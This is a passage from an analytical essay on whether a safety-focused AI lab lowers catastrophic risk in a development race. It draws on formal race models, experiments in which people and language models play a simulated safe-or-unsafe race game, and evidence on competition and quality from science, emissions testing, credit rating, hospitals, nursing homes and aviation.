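Most of this improvement comes from the cautious lab. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent, because a third of the danger would have almost disappeared. The rivals' response lowers the risk by only about 4 more points. By Gan's formulas, the cautious lab's chance of winning drops from a third to about 1 percent, which leaves the other two in an even race. A month's head start still improves a rival's odds enough to raise its expected payoff by about 2.3 percent, compared with 2.5 percent before.

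Gan compares one lab's restraint with a common rule. To judge whether a safety-focused lab does good by existing, the comparison has to be with a world that lacks it. Gan doesn't make that comparison, but the paper's results allow one. Replacement means three racing labs, and removal means two:

| World | This lab's research share | Each other lab's share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
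| Replacement by a racing lab | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Safety-focused lab, mild restraint | 10% | 46% | 68% |
| Safety-focused lab, more restraint | 5% | 44% | 65% |
| Safety-focused lab, coordinated pace | 0.06% | 35% | 57% |
| Removal, industry's danger fixed | No lab | 11% | 53% |
| Removal, each lab's danger fixed | No lab | About 34% | About 56% |

At the coordinated pace, the lab makes the world 18 points safer if a commercial lab would otherwise have taken its place, but 1 to 4 points more dangerous if nobody would have.

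The figure for removing a lab depends on how the model assigns danger to each lab. In Gan's main version, two labs at a given speed are together as dangerous as three, so the fall to 53 percent comes entirely from the remaining labs slowing to 11 percent. This assumption isolates the effect of competition and is not an estimate of how dangerous an extra lab is. In Gan's alternative, each lab carries a fixed amount of danger, so removing one removes a third of the total. The others then slow down much less, because each lab's speed still accounts for only a third of the original danger. The paper gives no numerical two-lab risk for this alternative, so the 34 and 56 percent in the table are approximate hand calculations from its formulas.

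Under that alternative assumption, removing the lab has almost the same effect as keeping it at the coordinated pace, because a lab that puts 0.06 percent of its computing power into capability research is barely competing.

A company that has to sell frontier models is more likely to resemble the mild case. If it put 10 percent of its computing power into research, it would finish about ten months after its rivals and still have a 19 percent chance of winning the prize. Having it in the race would be 7 points better than replacing it and 12 to 15 points worse than removing it. If a safety-focused lab races as hard as everyone else, its pace does no good, so any benefit has to come from something else it does.

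### Does it matter who wins?

People who defend building a safety-focused lab often argue that a careful developer should be the first to build advanced AI. Gan's model can't capture this argument, because in it a given speed is equally dangerous at any lab. Suppose the lab has a one-in-three chance of winning, and its victory would be 15 percentage points less likely to end in catastrophe than a rival's. Its presence then lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5 points, so on this ground alone it is worth having if the extra racing it causes raises the risk by less than 5.

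But a lab that believes its rivals are careless also has a reason to race harder. Stafford and colleagues model two states that may deploy a technology before they know how to use it safely. One state may deploy early partly to stop the other from cutting corners. This motive disappears in a version of the model where an accident harms only the state that caused it. An AI catastrophe would also harm others, so a lab that cares a great deal about safety might slow down for fear of its own models or speed up for fear of a rival's.

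### Safety research that rivals can use

The comparison of three labs with two assumes that everyone knows the same amount about safety in every world. A safety-focused lab might change that by publishing research that its rivals use. Gan varies how much each month of safety research teaches and recalculates the race:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs stay at 50% research | Research share they choose | Risk when they race |
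|---|---|---|---|
| 25% lower | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 100% higher | 32% | 95% | 44% |

Labs speed up as safety research improves. Across the higher rates, this cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain they would have had at their old speed, so better safety research still helps.

Labs also speed up when safety research becomes less productive. Waiting another month achieves little if the research teaches little, or if it has already taught so much that little danger remains. Gan's baseline is close to the point where waiting is most worthwhile for racing labs, so they wait less if productivity moves in either direction. Losing a quarter of the productivity therefore adds 14 points of risk, while gaining a quarter removes only 9. If rivals already depend on a safety-focused lab's research,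 replacing that lab with one that did none could raise risk by more than one would estimate from its latest contributions.

Suppose the safety-focused lab races exactly as hard as its two rivals, and nobody would have replaced it. By these numbers, three labs would be safer than two only if spillovers from that lab made everyone's safety research between 50 and 100 percent more productive, which is a lot to expect from one lab. If a commercial lab would have taken its place, any improvement in productivity counts in favour of the safety-focused lab.

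In Stafford and colleagues' model, safety research can raise the overall chance of disaster. At each stage, two states choose whether to deploy the technology and, if so, whether to use the most powerful version or a weaker, safer one. In an example with fairly low hostility and one state behind, both use the most powerful version whenever each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 percent, both wait, and if the state that is behind catches up, they use only the weaker version. Research that cut the danger of an attempt from 21 to 16 percent would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because both states would deploy the most powerful version instead of waiting.

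The labs in Gan's model adjust their research share gradually, so they offset only part of a safety improvement, whereas these states can switch from waiting to full deployment. They switch only if they were holding back because of the danger. If they already use their most powerful technology at every stage, making it safer reduces the risk. High hostility makes them more likely to do so, which means small safety advances are more likely to help in a bitter race.

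When a safety advance might backfire, Stafford and colleagues suggest waiting to share it until it reduces the danger substantially. Alternatively, researchers could make a weaker version of the technology safer, so that competitors have a reason to choose it. The paper is a preliminary 2022 draft about states and weapons, and its thresholds depend on the parameter values chosen, but it shows that sharing safety research isn't automatically good.

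### Mission-driven firms in ordinary markets

Economists call a market a mixed oligopoly when a firm with a social aim, typically a state-owned company, competes with a few profit-maximising firms. A well-known result is that the firm with the social aim can do less good by pursuing the public interest than by maximising its profit.

A small example shows why. Let the price be 1 minus the total output, and let it cost q²/2 to produce q units, so that each extra unit costs more than the one before. All firms choose their output at the same time. The mission-driven firm maximises the total benefit to consumers and firms, and its rivals maximise their own profits. The total benefit is then:

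| Commercial rivals | With the mission-driven firm | With a commercial firm in its place | With nobody in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.313 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 0.361 | 0.360 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.388 | 0.389 | 0.360 |
| 5 | 0.420 | 0.422 | 0.408 |

The mission-driven firm does more good than a commercial firm would when it has one or two rivals, but slightly less when it has three or more. It keeps producing until the last unit costs as much as buyers will pay, and its rivals cut back in response. Too much of the output then comes from the firm whose extra units cost the most to make. This result depends on each extra unit costing more than the last and on all firms choosing their output at the same time. If the mission-driven firm chose first and anticipated its rivals' response, it could never do worse than a commercial firm, because it could always choose the same output as that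 firm.

Here the mission-driven firm is always better than an empty place in the market but can be worse than a commercial replacement. Gan's race gives the reverse result, with a cautious AI lab better than a commercial replacement but possibly worse than an empty place. The results differ because extra output benefits buyers, while extra speed in the AI race endangers everyone. Still, a lab that turns down dangerous business should expect its rivals to take some of it, just as two rivals in this example together produce 5 more units for every 10 that the mission-driven firm withholds.

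### What the models leave out

None of these models lets staff change employers, so they can't represent a safety-focused lab's staff dispersing among its rivals. When Gan adds a lab, the existing labs lose no researchers. A real safety-focused lab may slow its rivals by hiring their best staff, or speed up the field by attracting people who would otherwise have done something else.

The models also leave out norms. In Gan's model, each lab spends a fixed share of its computing power on safety, so a rival can't copy a careful lab's testing practices out of embarrassment or because customers have begun to expect them. Norms could also make labs less careful, if a careful lab's decision to race convinces others that racing is respectable.

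Political influence could matter more than either. Gan's common rule, which leaves a 6 percent risk, reduces risk far more than any single lab can by holding back. Suppose a safety-focused lab races like the others, no other lab would have taken its place, and no common rule would have come about without it. To make up for the danger it adds as the third racing lab, it would have to raise the chance of such a rule by around 30 percentage points. A lab with real influence over legislation might conceivably do that, but one that opposed or weakened the rule could not use this defence.

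Finally, Gan assumes that the cautious lab stays cautious. A real lab has investors, competitors and employees who own shares, and in every month that it holds back, it can gain by speeding up. If a lab that starts at the coordinated pace has an even chance of racing from the start of the dangerous period, the expected risk is about 66 percent, halfway between 57 and 75. That is still better than if another lab had taken its place, but 10 to 13 points worse than if the lab had never existed and nobody had taken its place.

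## Experiments with people and AI models in simulated races

Formal models assume that labs calculate their best move. Experiments show what people do when they face a similar choice for real money, though the sums are small and their choices can't hurt anyone outside the game.

### A race between two companies

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han built a simple AI race for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired people online and asked each to act as a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round both players choose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a company one step forward and Unsafe moves it one and a half. Each round also earns the player a few points:

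| Player's choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20 percent chance of ending, so the average length is nine rounds. Whoever has taken the most steps wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie share the prize. Only a winner can suffer a setback, which means losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe.

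Take a race that ends after five rounds, with a maximum risk of 60 percent. If one player chooses Unsafe in the first round and Safe afterwards, and the other always chooses Safe, the first wins by 5.5 steps to 5. The winner has earned 106.4 points and has a 12 percent chance of losing them, so the expected result is about 94. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

| First player | Second player | First player's expected points | Second player's expected points |
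|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 55 | 55 |
| Unsafe once, then Safe | Always Safe | 94 | 5 |
| Unsafe once, then Safe | Starts Safe, then copies the first player's last move | 49 | 49 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 45 | 3 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 24 | 24 |

A single Unsafe move is very profitable if the rival doesn't respond with an Unsafe move. If the rival does, both players end up slightly worse off than if they had stayed safe.

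### What people chose

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. They also measured each player's taste for risk beforehand with a choice of gambles, but it did not predict how that player raced.

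The higher figure for the 10 percent version is less reliable than it looks. The researchers added that version after seeing the first results and recruited players for it later. About 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The difference between the versions is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for players' nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

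Choosing Unsafe at a 10 percent risk isn't reckless, because two players who always did so over nine rounds would expect 61 points each, against 59 for two who always chose Safe. At a 90 percent risk, the Unsafe pair would expect only 7 points each, yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In one analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. But some pairs drift into Unsafe play early and stay there, which makes each player's moves look like a response to the other's. The analysis that Domingos and Han planned in advance accounts for differences between pairs. In that analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds by only about 1.3 for a player whose own last move was Safe, and the result narrowly missed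 statistical significance.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result is only just statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with leaders more likely to choose Unsafe again. Unsafe moves are faster, so habitual risk-takers tend to be in the lead, which makes it hard to separate the effect of position from that of habit. The analysis also assumes that each step of lead or lag has the same effect, so it couldn't detect whether rivals race hardest when they are level, as formal models predict.

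### The evolutionary model behind the game

The experiment grew out of a theoretical model. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) first described it in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* and later developed it in *To regulate or not*. In the model, teams race each other and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Some always play Safe, some always play Unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they start with Safe and then copy their rival's last move.

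When the prize is near, the result depends on how likely a disaster is for a team that always plays Unsafe. If Unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, teams would be better off all playing Safe when that risk exceeds 33 percent, but safe strategies prevail only when it exceeds 78 percent. Between those values, teams keep choosing Unsafe even though they would all gain from safety. In one simulation, 81 percent of teams always played Unsafe when the risk was 75 percent, and none did when it was 90 percent. Unsafe play wins over a wider range of risks when each race has more teams, because a larger group is more likely to include a reckless team that reaches the prize first.

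Matching a rival's safety choices doesn't help when the prize is near, because a team that waits for its rival to cut corners before doing the same has already lost the lead. When the prize is far off, the gains from each round matter more than winning, and matching the rival protects cautious teams even if nobody monitors the race well.

People responded to risk much less sharply than the teams in the model. Domingos and Han therefore added a strategy that starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival, and they matched the data best by assuming a good deal of random behaviour. In this revised model, always playing Safe isn't stable at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can win by half a step with one early Unsafe move. At 90 percent risk, the stable strategy is to start Safe and then copy. A player who does this against an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind, where no setback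 can happen in the model, though a real lab couldn't escape a catastrophe by coming second.

### Language models as players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, with each model playing against a copy of itself. These are the shares of Unsafe choices over the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
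| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, came between the other two Gemini models.

Models and people can choose Unsafe at similar average rates but behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices, was a poor predictor of the model's. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. People also differed from one another far more than copies of most models did.

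When Pham and colleagues told models that the company's executive was very willing to take risks instead of very unwilling, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. They also tried races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent, so neither became steadily less safe as the number of companies grew. But they ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies, and the payoffs also changed with the number of companies. Two companies that both play Safe earn 1 point each per round, while five that all play Safe lose 0.2 each.

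It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues separately tested Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model, which recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The seven models in the table may do better, but the study doesn't show that they do.

These results are not evidence of how lab leaders would choose. They would matter more if labs began leaving such decisions to AI systems, because the wording of an instruction might then affect safety as much as competition does.

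### Role-playing the race

Role-play can include things these games leave out, such as governments, secrecy and negotiation. In Intelligence Rising, teams play two states and two technology companies, and each turn they choose policies and divide up their AI research. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, who came from think tanks, universities, insurers, AI companies and elsewhere. At least 39 included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance.

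The technology companies usually ended up racing each other. They stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally, and they tended to side with their own country's government. Rivals often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach without government intervention, and players often deceived each other even after making one.

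These patterns are plausible, but they are weaker evidence than the experiments. The three facilitators whose recollections Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected had helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. During play, they decided the results of players' actions, including how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risk, and many players were already interested in the subject. No comparison group played without rivals.

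### What competition itself changes

Every player in the two-company experiment also had a rival, so the results can show how people race but not whether they would have acted more safely without one. The best evidence comparing behavior with and without competition comes from outside AI.

In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and randomly assigned 18,123 people to one of the designs, with or without competition. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and earned 10 pence for each. In the competitive version, they got another 70 pence if they reported more than a randomly chosen participant, which gave them an extra reason to lie. In another design, some people competed for a £10 prize in a tedious task before everyone decided how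 much of 50 pence to give to charity.

On average, competition made behaviour worse by a very small amount, about 0.085 standard deviations. If behaviour in both groups follows a bell curve, a random person from the group without competition would behave better than a random person from the competitive group about 52 times in 100. The effect also varied a lot between experimental designs, with the true effects having a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the average effect. If those effects also follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten.

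Huber and colleagues calculate that one design picked at random could plausibly give a result anywhere from −0.48 to +0.31, which is a reason not to rely on any single experiment, including the simulated AI race. The average is also open to doubt, because the half of the designs that other teams rated as better showed no clear effect.

Lying about puzzles and giving to charity are distant from AI safety. The 45 designs do not clearly show that competition does more harm when bad behaviour helps people win, as cutting corners does in a race. People's moral behaviour affected their chances of winning in 26 of the designs, and the results of those 26 did not differ clearly from the rest. With so few designs in each group, only a large difference would have shown up.

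### A safety-first rival

No experiment described here tests what happens when one competitor puts safety first. The language models played against copies of themselves. Huber and colleagues measured how people behaved under competition, but not how they responded to an especially honest or generous competitor. In Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that players with both large resources and a good understanding of the risks were rare but could matter a great deal, either raising the risk by racing ahead or lowering it by sharing safety research and helping others coordinate. This is directly relevant to safety-focused labs, but it is the facilitators' impression, and they did not count how often players did either.

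In the two-company race, players could choose Safe every time, but nobody was assigned to do so. Players' choices were linked to their rival's last move, which suggests that they might respond to caution with caution, though the link could also reflect differences between pairs.

In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, a purely selfish player whose rival is certain to play Safe throughout does best by playing Unsafe exactly once. This gives an expected 103 points, compared with 97 for playing Unsafe twice and 59 for never playing it. So a player committed to safety could get a selfish rival to play Safe in all but one round, but would lose the race. Whether real people would be satisfied with a half-step lead is unknown.

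An experiment could test how a safety-focused lab affects the race. In every version, a setback would wipe out everybody's earnings, whoever caused it. In the first version, three companies would choose freely. In the second, one of the three would have to play Safe every time, and its rivals would know this. In the third, there would be only two companies. Comparing the second version with the first would test the effect of replacing a safety-focused lab with an ordinary one, and comparing it with the third would test the effect of removing the lab.

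Other versions could come closer to real labs. Researchers could let the safety-first player give up its caution, to see whether it does so after falling behind. They could also let it spend turns on research that makes everyone safer, which would test spillovers. To test dispersal, they could make each company a team and either put all the safety-minded people on one team or spread them across all three.

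The basic version is affordable. It would need roughly 140 races of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 8 percentage points in Unsafe choices, which is about the gap between the 10 and 60 percent versions of the original game. If a computer plays the company that is always safe, that means recruiting about a thousand people, twice as many as Domingos and Han did.

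## What other industries show about competition, quality and mission-driven rivals

The experiments in simulated races had small stakes. In other industries, economists have compared the quality of work at real organisations that faced more or less competition. More competition improved quality in some studies and reduced it in others. Much depends on whether buyers can judge quality, and on whether poor quality harms them or somebody else.

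### Rushing to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets more of the credit. Teams deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each shape fits the experimental data. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses these scores to measure the quality of the work separately from its importance.

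They studied 20,434 newly solved structures and predicted how often other papers would cite each one, using facts that scientists knew in advance, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising structures had about a 10 percent chance of being in a race between two teams, against 6 percent for the others. They were finished about two and a half months sooner and were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, which on a bell curve is like falling from the 50th percentile to about the 24th.

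The main alternative explanation for this result is that important proteins may be harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the molecule shrank the quality gap by only a tenth, but size doesn't capture every difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore used structural-genomics groups as a comparison, which are publicly funded teams whose mission is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other labs, so they have less reason to fear a rival.

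Quality also fell as importance rose in these groups, but only by about 0.26 standard deviations. Subtracting that from the fall at other labs leaves about 0.4 standard deviations, or three fifths of the fall at those labs, as the effect of competition. This estimate is probably low, because the publicly funded groups may race a little too.

A survey experiment supports the causal reading. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and told some that a rival was almost certainly working on it and others that nobody else was. Those with a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. Their score on a list of quality checks was only 3.4 percent lower, a much smaller drop than the one in time. But the project was imaginary, and scientists may not like to admit that they would skip checks.

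Even a modest reward for being first can produce this rushing. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier paper on the same field, found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, though they received less attention. Quality fell even though specialists could look up the scores, because teams earned rewards for being first that they didn't earn for being careful.

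The structural-genomics groups are this study's closest equivalent to a safety-focused lab. Their example suggests that a mission can protect quality when funding doesn't depend on winning, but the funding of a company that sells frontier models does. The groups' work also made later structures easier for everyone to solve. The study doesn't test whether their presence made other labs more careful.

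Later teams of scientists recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, though they usually had to repeat the experiment from the beginning. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. This kind of repair might not be possible after the worst AI accidents.

### Lenient emissions tests

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't compete on price, and most drivers want to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010, and counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles.

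About 93 percent of cars passed. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, so garages passed about one more of every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. Adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood and year, raised the figure to 0.09 points. The first rival had about three times this average effect, and the pass rate kept rising until the fifth or sixth rival.

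Garages don't choose their locations at random, so this pattern might reflect differences between neighbourhoods. Garages with many rivals might also do better repairs. Several further comparisons make these explanations less likely:

- Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, for instance those of a police department or a utility. Their pass rates did not rise when other garages were nearby.
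- Cars built before 2001 are easier to cheat on, because the rules allow them two incomplete self-checks instead of one. Among these cars each extra rival added 0.25 points to the pass rate, while among newer cars it added almost nothing.
- Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch garages, and competition had no clear effect on their results.

Other evidence also suggests that garages manipulate tests. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that immediately after a state tightened its emissions standards, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed.

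Competition affected new garages most, with each nearby rival raising their first-year pass rate by about 0.29 points, four times the effect on established garages. But with no rivals nearby, new garages had a pass rate almost a full point lower than established ones. On these estimates, new garages were more lenient than established ones only when they had more than four nearby rivals. So a business can enter a market with stricter standards than the incumbents and still be the most likely to loosen them under competitive pressure.

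A lenient emissions test benefits the owner of a polluting car but harms everyone who breathes the air. Failing a car made its owner 11 percent less likely to come back the next year, so honest garages lost customers to competitors. This case resembles the shared hazard from frontier AI more closely than the others do, because customers have little reason to pay to protect strangers. Giving customers better information would not help, since they would use it to find the most lenient garage.

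### A third credit-rating agency

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors use the grades, but the borrowers pay for them. For decades two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the business. Then a smaller rival, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses these differences to estimate how competition affected the two older agencies.

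Where Fitch gained more market share, the older agencies' ratings rose and became a poorer guide to bond prices. Standard & Poor's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, when there was little competition, firms it rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as safe. When there was a lot of competition, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

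Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where default was already hard to predict. Firms' accounts predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, which suggests it had not. They also used Fitch's 1995 market share to predict its later growth, so that later events could not drive the result.

*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined Fitch's growth with a different correction for unobserved differences between industries and found no significant link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. This weakens the evidence that competition inflated ratings, so the credit-rating case deserves less confidence than the other two.

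Becker and Milbourn think the most likely mechanism is reputation. An agency bears the cost of accuracy now in return for future business, and competition makes that future business less valuable. Reputation is also a slow check, because agencies first rate many bonds 10 or 20 years before repayment is due. Becker and Milbourn contrast rating agencies with stock analysts, whose accuracy improved with competition, according to other research. Investors pay analysts indirectly and find out much sooner whether a forecast was right.

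The identity of the new competitor may also matter. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after a fourth agency, DBRS, gained share, even though DBRS itself seems to have been relatively lenient. An entrant's standards are therefore a poor guide to how its rivals will respond.

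### When competition saved lives

England's National Health Service tried competition between hospitals twice, with opposite results. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities and family doctors, and negotiated prices with them. Nobody published hospitals' death rates until 1999. In *Competition and Quality* (2008), Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found that hospitals with more competitors cut their waiting times, which purchasers could see, but more of their heart-attack patients died.

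From 2006, patients in England could choose their hospital, and the government fixed the price of each treatment. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals that had many potential competitors with hospitals that had few, before and after the change. Heart-attack deaths fell more where competition was stronger. A market that was 10 percent less concentrated had a death rate about 3 percent lower, at no extra cost.

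Heart-attack patients rarely choose a hospital, because an ambulance takes them to one nearby. This makes their death rate a useful measure, since competing hospitals can't lower it just by attracting healthier patients. It also means any effect of competition on the death rate must have come from better management of the whole hospital, which is harder to demonstrate. Critics of the research have argued that city hospitals, which have more competitors, may have improved for other reasons.

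The two reforms differed in price-setting as well as in published information, so we can't tell from them how much each mattered alone. But the emissions tests also had fixed prices, and competition made their quality worse. When prices are fixed, businesses compete on whatever their customers value, so hospitals competed to keep patients alive and garages competed to pass drivers' cars.

Competition can also go together with protection for people who aren't customers. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* links competitive pressure to higher safety spending and lower workplace injury rates. Companies have their own reasons to avoid these injuries, which disrupt production and can lead to compensation claims. The finding is an association across firms, so it is weaker evidence of causation than the hospital reforms.

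The hospital case applies best to the everyday reliability of frontier AI, because customers can see it. They can't easily tell whether a model would behave differently in rare and dangerous circumstances. Competition could therefore make models more pleasant and dependable to use without reducing the worst risks, much as English hospitals in the 1990s shortened waiting times while more patients died.

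### Do mission-driven rivals raise standards?

Nonprofit nursing homes offer the most direct comparison with safety-focused labs. Families find it hard to judge the care a frail relative receives, and nonprofit and for-profit homes compete in the same towns. *Competitive Spillovers Across Non-Profit and For-Profit Nursing Homes* (David Grabowski and Richard Hirth, 2003) studied whether a larger nonprofit share improved the quality of for-profit homes.

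In the theory behind their study, nonprofits can push for-profit homes to improve even if nobody copies the nonprofits. Suppose that 100 families need a home and 40 of them can't judge quality. If all the homes are for-profit, a bad one can survive on those 40. Then nonprofits open and attract 30 of the 40, who trust an organisation that has no shareholders to pay. Of the 70 families left to the for-profit homes, 60 can judge quality, so a bad home loses most of its customers.

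Grabowski and Hirth found that where nonprofits had a larger share of the market, care was better in for-profit nursing homes and overall. A simple comparison could mislead because nonprofits may settle in places where care would be good anyway, for instance where families are richer or more demanding. To address this, they used only the part of the nonprofit share that they could predict from outside factors. Their result depends on the assumption that those factors did not affect quality in some other way.

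Later research supports parts of the argument. Grabowski, Hirth and three other researchers (2013) used patients' distance from the nearest nonprofit nursing home to compare similar patients in nonprofit and for-profit homes. Nonprofit patients returned to hospital less often and recovered more mobility. This suggests that families are right to trust nonprofits, but the researchers didn't test whether nonprofits improve their for-profit rivals.

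A mission-driven organisation may raise its rivals' standards and still come to behave more like them. Jill Horwitz and Austin Nichols (2009), in *Hospital Ownership and Medical Services*, found that American nonprofit hospitals were more likely to offer profitable services where for-profit hospitals were common.

The nursing-home mechanism would only partly carry over to AI. Cautious customers might choose a safety-focused lab because they trust it, leaving its rivals with customers who either check safety themselves or don't care about it. If most don't care, the rivals have less reason to be careful than before. A lab's safety focus is also a weaker signal of trustworthiness than a nursing home's nonprofit status, because a nonprofit can't pay profits to owners, whereas Anthropic has shareholders. Grabowski and Hirth's result makes it plausible that a careful competitor can lead its rivals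 to improve, but it concerns harms to the customer's own family, not to other people.

### Airlines, and the Boeing 737 MAX

Flying has become much safer even as airlines have competed fiercely, partly because competition doesn't govern every part of safety. Regulators must certify every aircraft design and can ground a fleet, and independent investigators publish the causes of crashes. Since 1976, American pilots and other staff have also been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

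In the late 1990s, American airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to study accident data together and agree on remedies. They aimed to cut the risk of dying in a crash by 80 percent within a decade, and by their own count they cut it by 83 percent, though better aircraft and navigation also contributed. Financial pressure still affected safety under the older rules. Nancy Rose (1990) studied 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones, especially small ones, had more accidents.

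Airlines have a strong selfish reason to cooperate, because a crash at one airline frightens passengers away from the others too. They also learn from frequent small failures, usually long before those failures kill anyone. Reports of small failures would help AI labs less if their most dangerous failures weren't preceded by smaller ones.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this system can fail. In December 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet. When American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered it the next summer, Boeing dropped the idea of designing a new aircraft and instead put larger engines on the 737. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. In its final form, the software could act on a single faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

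The House Transportation Committee's investigation (2020) blamed the 737 MAX crashes on cost and schedule pressure, along with Boeing's concealment of information from the regulator, airlines and pilots. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. This gave Boeing a reason to play down the plane's new software, which the pilots' manuals did not explain. Airlines favored a plane that needed little retraining, but they could not see the danger that came with it.

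Regulation also failed. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix, yet the agency let the planes keep flying. Nobody can know whether Boeing would have built a safer aircraft without Airbus, since a monopolist might also have reused an old design to save money. But the sequence of events is clear enough to be a warning for AI, where labs do much of the testing of their own models.

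The cases compare as follows:

| What researchers compared | Effect on quality or safety | Could buyers observe quality? | Resemblance to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important and less important protein structures | Lower with more competition | Specialists could, but being first paid more | Fairly close on speed, but later teams can repair the work |
| Garages with more or fewer rivals nearby | Lower with more competition | They saw the result, and wanted a pass | Close on shared harm, but no race to be first |
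| Credit ratings as Fitch grew | Lower, though disputed | Only years later | Close on hidden risk and slow feedback |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | More deaths, shorter waits | Waiting times, but not death rates | Close on neglect of hidden risks |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Fewer deaths | Partly | Close for everyday reliability, weak for catastrophe |
| Nursing homes with more or fewer nonprofit rivals | Higher with more nonprofits | Some families could | The nearest case to a safety-focused lab, but harm falls on customers |
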